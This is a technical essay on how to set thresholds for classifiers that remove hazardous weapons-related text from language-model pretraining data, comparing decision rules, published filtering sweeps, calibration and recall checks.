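Suppose the developer's advisers agree only that the cost ratio is between 1,000 and 50,000. The regret of a threshold at a given ratio is its total cost minus the cost of the best option at that ratio. Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is always largest at one end of the range, so the developer needs to check only the two ends. The figures below are in millions of benign documents.

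| Option | Total cost at 1,000 | Total cost at 50,000 | Regret at 1,000 | Regret at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 10.0 | 500.0 | 8.5 | 487.0 |
| A | 2.1 | 100.1 | 0.6 | 87.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 26.0 | 0 | **13.0** |
| C | 8.1 | 13.0 | **6.6** | 0 |
| Remove everything | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.0 |

B's largest regret is about 13 million and C's is 6.6 million, so the rule selects C without anyone having to estimate how likely each ratio is. Anderson and Zachary (2022) report in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that this appeals to public planners, because a clear procedure protects them from charges of favouritism.

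Minimising the maximum regret works better than minimising the worst total cost. Suppose one adviser insists on including a ratio of a million. At that ratio, C costs 108 million and discarding the corpus costs 100 million, so a developer who minimised the worst cost would train no model, to save 8 million in the most extreme case. The minimax-regret rule still selects C, because discarding everything would cost far more than necessary if the ratio were 1,000.

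The rule is still sensitive to the ends of the range. Between B and C, it selects C whenever the midpoint of the range is above about 17,500. If the upper limit is 30,000 instead of 50,000, B's largest regret falls to 5.0 million and the rule selects B. The advisers would struggle to justify one limit over the other, so they would end up arguing about the extremes of the ratio instead of the ratio itself. Anderson and Zachary make the same complaint about planning, where an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios replaces arbitrary probabilities.

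Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. With the upper limit still at 30,000, B is ahead. If a supplier then offers another filter that misses only 30 documents but wrongly removes 8.3 million, B's largest regret rises to 6.80 million, because the new filter has a much lower loss than B at a ratio of 30,000. The new filter's largest regret is 6.83 million and C's stays at 6.60 million, so the rule now selects C, even though C doesn't have the lowest loss at any ratio. An engineer who wanted C could get it selected by adding the supplier's filter to the shortlist.

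The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and Manski answers it in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He argues that this kind of consistency is not a virtue in itself, and that a choice is sound if no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. A unique minimax-regret choice always passes that test. C passes it in the example because B is worse at high ratios and the supplier's filter is worse at low ones. This answers the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help a developer whose staff can influence the shortlist. That developer should fix the list of options and the range of ratios before anyone calculates a regret.

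A more serious problem for a hazard filter is that the answer depends on the unit of regret. The table measures regret in benign documents, and dividing by the cost ratio converts it to hazardous documents. B's largest regret is then 260 and C's is about 6,600, so B is the better choice by a wide margin. Measuring in benign documents makes sense if the developer knows roughly what a benign document is worth but is unsure how much harm a miss does, while hazardous documents make sense as the unit if the uncertainty is mostly about the value of the lost text. Both are uncertain here, but estimates of harm vary more, which favours the table's unit and therefore C.

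### Decision curves

A graph can show all of this without choosing a winner. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves for medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The curve shows an option's net benefit across a range of cost ratios. For a hazard filter, counted over the whole corpus,

net benefit = correct removals − false removals ÷ R

Net benefit is measured in hazardous documents, so a filter with a net benefit of 8,500 is as good as one that removes 8,500 hazardous documents and no benign ones. Removing nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

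| Cost ratio | A | B | C | Remove everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **7,000** | −500 | −70,100 | −989,900 |
| 1,000 | 7,900 | **8,500** | 1,900 | −90,000 |
| 5,000 | 7,980 | **9,300** | 8,300 | −10,000 |
| 50,000 | 7,998 | 9,480 | **9,740** | 8,000 |

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a test if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. B meets this criterion if that range is 1,000 to 15,000. If the range extends to 50,000, neither B nor C has the highest net benefit throughout.

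Comparing a curve's height at different ratios can mislead. In this table, B's advantage at 1,000 looks very large and C's at 50,000 looks small because net benefit is measured in hazardous documents. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that decision curves hold the harm assigned to a missed case constant across the curve, and that the area under a decision curve has no meaningful interpretation.

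Flores and colleagues show that net benefit and regret contain the same information on different scales, and propose averaging regret over only the plausible range of cost ratios. The result depends on how the ratios are weighted. If the unit is benign documents and every ratio from 1,000 to 50,000 counts equally, the average ratio is 25,500 and C is best. If each doubling counts equally instead, so that the range from 1,000 to 2,000 has the same weight as the range from 20,000 to 40,000, the average is about 12,500 and B is best.

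The point where the best option changes is more useful. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies, at most, are worth doing to find one dangerous cancer. A developer can similarly ask each adviser how many benign documents they would discard to keep one more hazardous document out of the corpus. Advisers who answer 2,000 and 15,000 differ by a factor of more than seven, but both should choose B. If the answers fall on both sides of 17,500, where the best option changes, the advisers can discuss whether to give up 7 million benign documents to catch 400 more hazardous ones, instead of debating the exact ratio.

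## What models trained at different thresholds have shown

Most of the calculations so far count documents, but an adviser choosing between thresholds B and C would also want to know how each one affects the finished model. A developer can measure this directly with a sweep, which involves filtering the same corpus at several thresholds, training a model from scratch on what each one leaves, and testing every model on hazardous and useful subjects. Plotting the two sets of results against each other shows how much useful ability is lost with each reduction in hazardous ability.

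### What a sweep costs

Comparing thresholds is expensive mainly because each one requires training a new model. The developer scores the corpus only once and can then apply any threshold to the same scores. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole corpus in about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and building and running the filter added 0.83% to the computation of a training run. Training each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 chips, which comes to about $31,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Even for models this small, a sweep of ten thresholds, with three models at each to show how much results vary by chance, would cost over $900,000, compared with the team's $476,000 contract for all its pretraining runs.

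Smaller models cost less to train, but they may learn so little about the hazard that a filter has no knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained until their unfiltered model answered half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and they added extra science to the last phase of training partly to raise that score. Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine instead, which also has the advantage of established exams. Even then, they had to train on educational web pages, because their models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages.

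### Four settings of one filter

The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues begins with the keyword list described earlier. To make the list, the team used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, then kept only the terms that were common enough in those papers relative to papers on general biology.

The list had 98% recall on a test set of scientific papers and web pages, but the team had drawn the web pages from documents that the list had already flagged. The list was therefore certain to catch every hazardous web page in the test. Hazardous pages with fewer than two of the terms could not appear there, so the test does not show how many such pages the list misses. Selecting web pages this way also lowered the measured precision, from 58% on the papers alone to 44% with the web pages included. Shilov and colleagues cite the 44% as evidence that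 good labels are hard to get at scale, while O'Brien and colleagues consider better classifiers a tractable engineering problem.

Using the list alone is the same as setting the second classifier's threshold to zero, because the filter then removes everything the list flags. The team's variants therefore fall on a single scale, from no filter, through thresholds of 0.5 and 0.0105, to a threshold of zero.

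The paper's benchmark tables leave out the model filtered at 0.5, but EleutherAI's public page for one of the released models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists its results with the others. Each model in the table below used a single filter setting throughout training.

| Threshold of the second classifier | Removed from the last phase | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
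|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| 0.0105 | 4.96% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| 0 (keywords alone) | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Each question in both versions of WMDP-Bio has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25% on average. In the cloze version, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the four together, and count the most probable as its choice.

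The first removals lowered the hazardous scores the most. A threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of the main pretraining corpus and, with the last phase included, about 5.7 million documents in all. The average of the two hazardous scores fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about one point per million documents removed. Using the keywords alone removed 8.42% of the main corpus. This discarded another 37 million documents but lowered the average by only 3.8 more points, or about a tenth of a point per million. A threshold of 0.0105 achieved 3.2 of those 3.8 points while removing little more than half as many documents in the last phase as the keywords alone did.

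On these figures, 0.0105 looks like a good choice, but the team did not choose it by comparing finished models. In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues write that they "settled on" this threshold and that more tuning might have improved the results. They did not derive it from a cost ratio or a ceiling on misses, although it fits their preference for over-filtering better than 0.5 does.

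### How much of the difference is noise

The multiple-choice test has 868 questions and the cloze test has 1,076, so each score has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answered the same questions. But each row of the table comes from a single trained model, and another run at the same threshold could have scored differently. Filtering clearly helps. The gap between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.0105, about 3 points on each test, is probably real, but the gap between 0.0105 and the keywords alone could easily be due to chance.

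Two further models support this reading. One used the keywords alone in the main phase and a threshold of 0.0105 in the last phase. It scored 34.0% on multiple choice, lower than the model that used the keywords alone throughout, even though its own filter was less strict. The other used the two settings in the opposite order and scored 36.8%, higher than the model that used 0.0105 throughout, even though its own filter was stricter. On the cloze test, the first of these two models scored higher than the second.

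The scores on the four general tests are no steadier. Their average is highest at 0.0105, but this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because most of the rise comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% before the last phase of training to 47% at the end, so the score can move by 16 points for reasons unrelated to hazards. MMLU falls slightly at every step of the table, by 1.7 points in total. A slow loss of useful knowledge would produce this pattern, but the first mixed model scored 44.8%, almost the same as the unfiltered model.

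The choice of questions can also change which filter looks better. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of its 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so the team excluded these from the multiple-choice test. The strict filter (keywords alone) had a lower hazardous score than the weaker one on the full set, 39.9% against 41.2%, but a higher score after the 405 questions were excluded, 34.7% against 33.9%.

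Another limit is that the cloze score was already within a point of guessing at a threshold of 0.0105, so a stricter filter could hardly lower it. The curve may flatten partly for this reason, and a stricter filter might still remove knowledge that a larger model or a more demanding test would reveal.

### Anthropic's sweep

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and built six classifiers to detect it. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of dangerous items. Another flagged documents that a language model specialised in harmful text predicted much better than a second model did. The most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, prompted with a written description of the forbidden content. Its F1 was 0.96, just ahead of the 0.94 for a much smaller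 model trained on labelled examples.

The team had no labelled documents for this comparison, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless ones were answers to science questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Sonnet that does not refuse. The winning classifier was therefore judging exam answers written by essentially the same model, but a corpus consists mostly of other kinds of writing.

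Sonnet was also too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scored every document with the small classifier and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. This made the filter worse, and the resulting models did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filter. Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suspect that the definition of harm is too subtle to convey in a prompt. They used the small classifier alone for the final sweep.

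For each threshold they compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one trained on the same number of documents. Because guessing gives 25%, they measured only the part of the score above that:

remaining hazardous ability = (filtered accuracy − 25%) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured from a baseline of 25%, that is a drop from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that the team reports. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points, and if these margins are standard errors, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%.

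The same calculation for the average hazardous scores reported by O'Brien and colleagues gives reductions of 41% at a threshold of 0.5 and 62% at 0.0105. Their filter isn't necessarily better, because the models, corpora and questions differed. Still, Anthropic's highlighted setting left two thirds of the measured hazardous ability in place. It suits a developer whose first requirement is no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless science.

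The results at 0.939 may look better than they should because of how the team chose that threshold. When a researcher tries many thresholds and highlights one with a good result on both sides, part of that result is likely to be luck. Filtering lowered the team's mathematics scores at some thresholds and raised them at others. Training a new pair of models at 0.939, or testing the existing pair on new questions, would give a fairer estimate. The team also did not publish the share of the corpus removed at 0.939, so outsiders cannot work out how many documents the filter discards.

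### Combining two classifiers

Two classifiers can run in a chain, which removes a document only if both flag it, or in parallel, which removes it if either does. A chain wrongly removes fewer documents than either classifier alone but misses more hazardous ones, and a parallel pair does the opposite.

Suppose the developer combines the invented filter at threshold B with a second, weaker classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-removal rate, and the two make their mistakes independently. The chain's recall is then 0.95 × 0.90, and its false-removal rate is 0.01 × 0.02. The parallel pair misses only the hazardous documents that both classifiers miss, which make up 0.05 × 0.10 of all hazardous documents.

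| Rule | Recall | False-removal rate | Misses | False removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 95% | 1% | 500 | about 1.0 million |
| Second classifier alone | 90% | 2% | 1,000 | about 2.0 million |
| Chain (both flag) | 85.5% | 0.02% | 1,450 | about 20,000 |
| Parallel (either flags) | 99.5% | 2.98% | 50 | about 3.0 million |

If one miss counts as much as 1,000 false removals, the chain is slightly better than B alone, with a weighted total equivalent to removing 1.47 million benign documents against 1.5 million. If one miss counts as much as 10,000 false removals, the totals are 3.5 million for the parallel pair, 6 million for B and 14.5 million for the chain. The parallel pair also has fewer misses and fewer false removals than threshold C, which has 100 misses and 8 million false removals.

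Real classifiers make correlated mistakes. If both classifiers had learned from the same labelled papers, they would tend to miss the same unusual documents. In the worst case, the second would catch nothing that B missed, and running the two in parallel would add false removals without raising recall. Chen and colleagues may have run into this problem when they used their list of dangerous names in parallel with the small classifier. Adding the list did not consistently improve the trade-off, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained those names.

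Maini and colleagues combined two classifiers in parallel. A language model and a smaller classifier each rated web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and the team kept the higher rating to find as many unsafe pages as possible. Applying a threshold to the higher rating removes exactly the pages that either classifier would remove at that threshold. The two scales have to match, though, because if one classifier generally gives higher scores, its ratings will determine nearly all the decisions.

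O'Brien and colleagues scored long documents in pieces, which also amounts to taking the highest score. If each piece of a benign text had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a text of ten pieces would have a 9.6% chance of removal. At the same threshold, the filter is therefore more likely to wrongly remove a book or long report than a short web page.

A developer should set the first stage of a chain for very high recall, since no later stage can recover a document that the first one misses. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their keyword list. The second stage can restore some precision, but its threshold also has to be low. If the first stage catches 98% of the hazardous documents and the second catches 95% of those, the chain's recall is 93%.

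### Removing words instead of documents

Changing the threshold moves a filter along its curve, but changing what the filter removes can shift the whole curve. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing medical text in two ways, as whole documents and as single tokens. They set the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data. They then measured the models' loss on medical papers, which should be high, and on biology papers, which should be low. Token filtering did less damage to biology across the whole range of thresholds.

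This is because most documents contained some medical text. Only about 23% had no medical tokens, and many had just a few. A document filter can either discard a page that has a few medical passages, along with the rest of its text, or let those passages through. The document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, but only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

The difference grew with scale. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss on medical text to what an unfiltered model would reach with about one thirtieth of the computation. Replacing each medical token with a placeholder raised it to what an unfiltered model would reach with less than one seven-thousandth. Models trained with either method scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their other scores did not drop, except slightly in biology after token filtering.

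The filter also has to run from the beginning of training. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective. Filtering only the last phase to save money would lose far more effectiveness than a small change in threshold could recover.

### Wrong labels and aggressive thresholds

Their next experiment tested how much a classifier's mistakes matter. Rathi and Radford took the output of their best token classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped some of its decisions at random. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of flipped decisions is r, the new error rate is

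error = 1 − a × (1 − r) − r × (1 − a)

If a filter is 89% accurate, flipping 5% of its decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases in error like this made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect, which resembles the saturating damage curve.

Randomly flipping labels causes both misses and false removals, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The misses probably caused most of the drop in the filter's effectiveness, since removing extra benign tokens does not teach a model medicine. Random misses may also be worse than a real classifier's, because a flipped label can let through even the most clearly medical sentence, while a real classifier tends to miss passages that look only slightly medical.

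The earlier experiment with removable modules found that filtering accurately labelled text worked better in larger models. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their classifier had an error rate of 11%. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few dangerous examples the filter misses.

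A developer with a poor classifier could avoid most misses by lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford argue that this can work for large models, because they can learn benign subjects well even after the filter removes much of the benign text. In their sweep, more aggressive filters moved the larger models closer to the ideal combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. However, these filters also made models of any given size worse in every domain.

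But the classifier in that sweep was their best one, set to unusually low thresholds. Its precision at those thresholds was low, but it still ranked tokens well. A classifier that ranked tokens poorly would have to discard more benign text to reach the same recall, and the sweep does not show how much more. In a separate comparison, the team set classifiers of different quality to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and the better classifiers made better filters. Lowering the threshold can therefore compensate for a weak classifier only by discarding more benign text, so the argument holds only if the developer has enough computing power and text to make up for the loss.

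### How leakage matters more as a model improves

None of these sweeps controlled exactly how much hazardous text the filter missed. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, controlled the equivalent amount for harmless skills, such as responding to check in chess. They left the text unchanged but let the model learn from only a chosen share f of the examples of the skill. They then compared models that had reached the same loss on everything else.

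Their main result is a formula for the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds with share f = f × odds with all examples + (1 − f) × odds with none

The last term matters because a model learns part of a skill from other text, and no threshold can remove that part. When a chess model that had never learned from positions in check was given such positions with several legal replies, the legal reply it ranked highest matched the move actually played in 64% of them, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

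Early in training, the odds for a chess model with no examples were about 13% of those for a fully trained one. That figure had fallen to about 1.5% by the time the models were much better at chess in general. Putting both values into the formula shows the effect of different leaks.

| Share of examples that leak | Odds kept, early in training | Odds kept, after much progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 31% |
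| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.5% |
| None | 13% | 1.5% |

Reducing the leak from 10% to 1% cuts the odds by about a third in the early model and by more than three quarters in the later one. A sweep on weak models would therefore understate the benefit of a strict threshold.

Large reductions in odds can also leave accuracy high. If a fully trained model has odds of 50 to 1 of answering a question correctly, it is right 98% of the time. In the later model, a 10% leak reduces those odds to 5.7 to 1, or 85% accuracy. If the question is harder and the fully trained model is right only half the time, the same leak reduces accuracy to 10%. A small leak therefore preserves much more accuracy on easy material than on difficult material, which may partly explain why the models trained on Spanish stories learned so much from the few that the filter missed.

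The formula closely predicted the results for check in chess and was fairly accurate for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model. It was much less accurate for several other skills, including some in the board game Othello. A weapons procedure combines many facts and skills, so its curve could differ from all of these.

### Where the trade-off turns steep

Across these studies, the first removals generally reduce hazardous knowledge a great deal for each document lost. Once the filter starts taking text from neighbouring subjects, each further reduction requires removing more documents. In O'Brien and colleagues' work, going from a threshold of 0.0105 to the keywords alone reduced hazardous knowledge very little for each extra document removed. The strict Wikipedia filter described earlier and Chen and colleagues' most aggressive settings fit the same pattern, since both mainly harmed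 knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

Where the turn lies is much less certain. If two models answer about 30% of questions correctly and their answers are unrelated, a test needs roughly 33,000 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. With 868 questions, the difference would have to be about 6 points to have the same chance of being detected. No published sweep on weapons-related knowledge comes near one-point precision, so in the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, the turn could lie anywhere between a threshold of 0.5 and filtering by keywords alone.

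Loss on hazardous text is a more sensitive measure than accuracy on WMDP, because it is measured on every token and has no floor at 25%, which is about what a model scores by guessing on WMDP's four-choice questions. Rathi and Radford used loss to compare models. However, a model may lower its loss by predicting a paper's style better without learning its method. WMDP has a related weakness, since it tests facts that its makers considered safe to publish, and a person who knows them may still be unable to make anything hazardous.

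The turning point also depends on the proxy domain. Rathi and Radford's document classifier found medicine in 18% of their documents, so a filter that removes 3% of the tokens can remove almost exclusively medical text. If only 1 document in 10,000 is hazardous, a filter that removes 3% of the corpus makes at least 299 false removals for every correct one. The range of removal shares that was useful in the medical sweep therefore cannot guide a weapons filter. Medicine is also an unusually broad target, and Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *DETER*, which also removed medicine from models with up to about a billion parameters, cautions that its trends may not extend to real hazards or larger models.

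A developer therefore needs to test a range of thresholds on its own corpus with its own classifier, and small models may be enough for much of this work. Marosi and Antal measured how withholding examples affected models with up to 1 billion parameters, and used the results to closely predict the delay in learning six skills in models with 7 billion. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a developer could test a dozen thresholds on small models, measure loss on hazardous text and on neighbouring subjects, and then train larger models only at the two or three thresholds around where the loss curve turns. Repeating those larger runs would show whether the remaining differences are greater than chance would produce.

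## Checking that the threshold holds on the real corpus

A developer chooses a threshold using thousands of labelled documents, then applies it to hundreds of millions of unlabelled ones. The error rates on the corpus can differ from those on the test set. Hazardous text is usually much rarer in the corpus, some documents are far longer, and some kinds of text may not appear in the test set at all. The labels may also share the classifier's mistakes, which makes the test results look too good. Checking for these problems before training takes little work compared with finding them in a finished model.

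### Whether the scores are probabilities

If a classifier is calibrated, about 1% of the documents that score 0.01 are hazardous. To test this, the developer draws documents from several narrow bands of scores, has people label them, and compares the share of hazardous documents in each band with the scores in that band. Of 1,000 documents that score about 0.01, roughly 10 should be hazardous. Chance alone could make the count 4 or 17, but a count of 40 would mean that scores in that band are about four times too low.

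*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that classifiers often give over-confident probabilities, meaning scores too close to 0 or 1. In a hazard filter, an over-confident score can put a document with a real chance of being hazardous below the threshold.

A well-calibrated filter can still be useless. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every document a score equal to the prevalence, but it could not tell any two documents apart. The paper also shows that a classifier can support the right decisions without being calibrated everywhere. With a threshold of 0.001, it is enough that documents scoring above it have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hazardous and those scoring below it have less. Labels from around the threshold are therefore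 more useful than labels from the top of the range, where nearly everyone would agree on removal.

One standard way to repair the scores is to order the labelled bands by score and merge any two neighbouring bands where the share of hazardous documents falls as the score rises. The developer repeats this until the share never falls, then replaces the original scores in each band with that band's share. Flores and colleagues note that this is equivalent to taking the convex hull of the classifier's ROC curve, as in Provost and Fawcett's method. When hazards are rare, the low bands contain few hazardous documents, so the repaired scores there are rough estimates.

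### Correcting for a training set rich in hazards

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, warn that a classifier trained on data with the wrong prevalence gives probabilities that are not valid on real data. The correction is simplest in odds, the chance that a document is hazardous divided by the chance that it is benign:

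corrected odds = original odds × (odds in the corpus ÷ odds in the training set)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a document is hazardous equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely its text is among hazardous documents than among benign ones. Only the prior odds depend on prevalence, so the formula divides out the training set's prior odds and multiplies by the corpus's.

Read as a literal probability, the threshold of 0.0105 implied a cost ratio of about 94. But 34% of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' training set were hazardous (67,517 of 198,184), which makes the training odds 0.52. Suppose that 5% of the documents the classifier reviewed were hazardous, for odds of 0.053. Using the formula to adjust the threshold's own odds of 0.0106 for this lower rate gives about 0.0011. The implied cost ratio is 1 divided by these adjusted odds, or about 925.

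This calculation assumes a prevalence of 5%, which is the share of hazardous documents among those that reached the classifier, not in the whole corpus. The team also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and it marked 11% of them as hazardous.

| Share of reviewed documents that are hazardous | Cost ratio implied by 0.0105 |
|---|---|
| 34% (as in the training set) | 94 |
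| 11% (Llama's labels) | about 380 |
| 5% (assumed) | about 925 |
| 1% (assumed) | about 4,800 |

Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 implies a ratio near 0.07 if read literally. They did not publish the share of hazardous documents in their classifier's training set. If that share was half, and 1 in 10,000 documents in the corpus was hazardous, the same threshold would imply a ratio of about 650. Because two plausible guesses can make a setting that looks reckless fairly cautious, neither team's threshold can be read as a considered judgement of how bad each kind of error is.

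The formula is more useful to a developer who already has a cost ratio. For a ratio of 1,000 and the 5% prevalence above, the right threshold on the classifier's original scores is about 0.0097. A developer who forgot the correction and used 0.001 would be filtering as though the ratio were about 9,800.

Elkan's proof of the formula assumes that only the prevalence changes, so that hazardous documents in the corpus resemble the hazardous ones in the training set, and benign documents resemble the benign ones. That is doubtful for a classifier trained mostly on scientific papers and used on web pages, so 925 is only an illustration. The correction also leaves the ranking of documents unchanged. If the classifier ranked a hazardous document below a million recipes, the filter still cannot remove it without removing the recipes too.

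Often the developer doesn't know the prevalence either. A common way to estimate it is to start with a guess, use that guess to correct all the scores, take their average as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. In a simulation, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that the estimate got worse as calibration worsened, though it stayed much closer to the true prevalence than it would have been with no correction. The prevalence of a rare hazard is harder to estimate. If a corpus of 100 million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones, and the benign documents score 0.001 too high on average, the error adds about 100,000 to the estimated number of hazardous documents. The sign of this failure is a large gap between the average corrected score and the share of hazardous documents that people find in a random sample.

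### Long documents

As the previous section explained, a filter that removes a document when any chunk exceeds the threshold wrongly removes long documents more often. If the classifier wrongly flags a share e of benign chunks, and its mistakes are independent, the false-removal rate for a benign document of k chunks is

1 − (1 − e)^k

With an error of 0.5% per chunk, the rate grows as follows.

| Chunks in the document | Chance of false removal |
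|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39% |

The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so 20 full chunks are about the length of a long novel. A test set of articles and web pages would contain few documents that long, so its false-removal rate would be almost useless for estimating the rate for books. The chunks of one book resemble each other, so the classifier tends to flag several or none, and the true rate for a 20-chunk book lies between 0.5% and 9.5%.

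*DETER* avoids the problem with a classifier that turns each chunk into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and scores the result once. But averaging can hide a short dangerous passage in a long, otherwise harmless document, and even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents.

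To find out which problem a filter has, the developer can plot the share of documents removed against their length and have people read some long documents from both sides of the threshold. If the share removed rises with length but most of the long removed documents are harmless, false alarms are accumulating. If the readers often find hazardous passages in long documents that the filter kept, averaging is diluting the scores of those passages too much.

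Raising the chunk threshold for long documents would reduce false alarms. But keeping the false alarm rate at 0.5% for a 20-chunk document requires a rate of only 0.025% per chunk, and a threshold that high would miss more hazardous passages. It is usually better to keep the threshold and remove only the flagged chunk.

### Text that the labels leave out

O'Brien and colleagues started with expert-labelled papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Because hazardous knowledge could also appear in news articles, exam questions or lecture transcripts, they had a small language model rewrite each hazardous paper in those three forms. They then added the web pages labelled by Llama. Even so, 90% of the hazardous documents in the classifier's training set were papers or rewritten papers. A rewritten paper probably keeps much of the original's vocabulary, whereas a forum post may use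 slang, abbreviations and misspellings.

Even a modest gap of this kind can make a good test result misleading. Suppose that threshold B catches 95% of the hazardous papers and articles in the invented corpus but only 40% of the hazardous forum posts, translations and transcripts, and that these make up a fifth of the hazardous documents. Overall recall is then 84%, and the filter misses 1,600 hazardous documents instead of 500. If the test set contains only papers and articles, the measured recall will still be 95%.

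*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a large labelled collection of web pages, shows a way to find such gaps. The researchers wanted to collect pages about code and mathematics, not remove them, but their way of measuring recall also suits a hazard filter. They took 30 manually checked websites about code, found 330,934 pages from those sites in a sample of the web, and counted how many each filter selected. A simple classifier selected only 25.2%. For mathematics, a similar classifier could reach 98.5% recall, but only with a threshold so low that it selected nearly half of all pages.

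A developer of a hazard filter could ask biosecurity experts to list forums, archives and video channels where they would expect dangerous material, then measure how much of that material the filter catches. If recall on one of these sources is far below recall on the test set, the test documents do not represent that source well. Chen and colleagues suspected a mismatch between test documents and real ones only after they had trained models and their two-step filter had failed.

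Other languages need a separate test. A list of English technical terms may match nothing in a Russian or Chinese protocol, and a document with no matches never reaches the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues did not have this problem because their main corpus was in English. For a multilingual corpus, the developer can translate known hazardous documents and check whether the filter still removes them. Even without labels, a removal rate close to zero in one language is a warning if the filter often removes documents on the same subjects in English.

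### Labels that share the classifier's blind spots

All of these checks depend on labels, which often come from a language model. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the terms for O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list and labelled the web pages in both the classifier's training set and its test set. If Llama labels some kind of dangerous text as harmless, the classifier learns to pass it, and the test counts each pass as correct.

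Suppose that 1,000 documents are truly hazardous and the labelling model recognises 900 of them. The filter removes 95% of those 900 but only 10 of the other 100. Its recall is 95% when measured against the model's labels, but its true recall is 86.5%. A larger test set labelled by the same model would not reveal the difference.

*DETER* has a more direct version of the problem, because the classifier that filtered its corpus also sorted the held-out evaluation documents into medical and general. The paper acknowledges that the filter and the evaluation may share blind spots. It also tests the models on PubMed papers and medical exams assembled by others, which it describes as helpful but not exhaustive. A model that does poorly on documents chosen by the classifier but well on an outside exam has probably learned from text the classifier missed.

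People can also check the labelling model by labelling a sample of documents by hand. *DETER* did this with 300 documents, and its labelling model reached an F1 of 0.89 against the hand labels. The filter removed 99% of the documents that the model labelled as medical, but the share would probably be lower with hand labels.

Reading only the documents the filter removed does not reveal how many hazardous documents it missed. Chen and colleagues reviewed samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the content the team wanted to remove, which is evidence about precision. *DEMUN* (2026), a project that searches a library's scanned pages for printed music, had the same limitation. Its first filter flagged about 100,000 of 4 million pages, and about 1,500 of the flagged pages contained music. The false-positive rate was easy to calculate from these numbers, but counting the misses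 would have meant checking every unflagged page.

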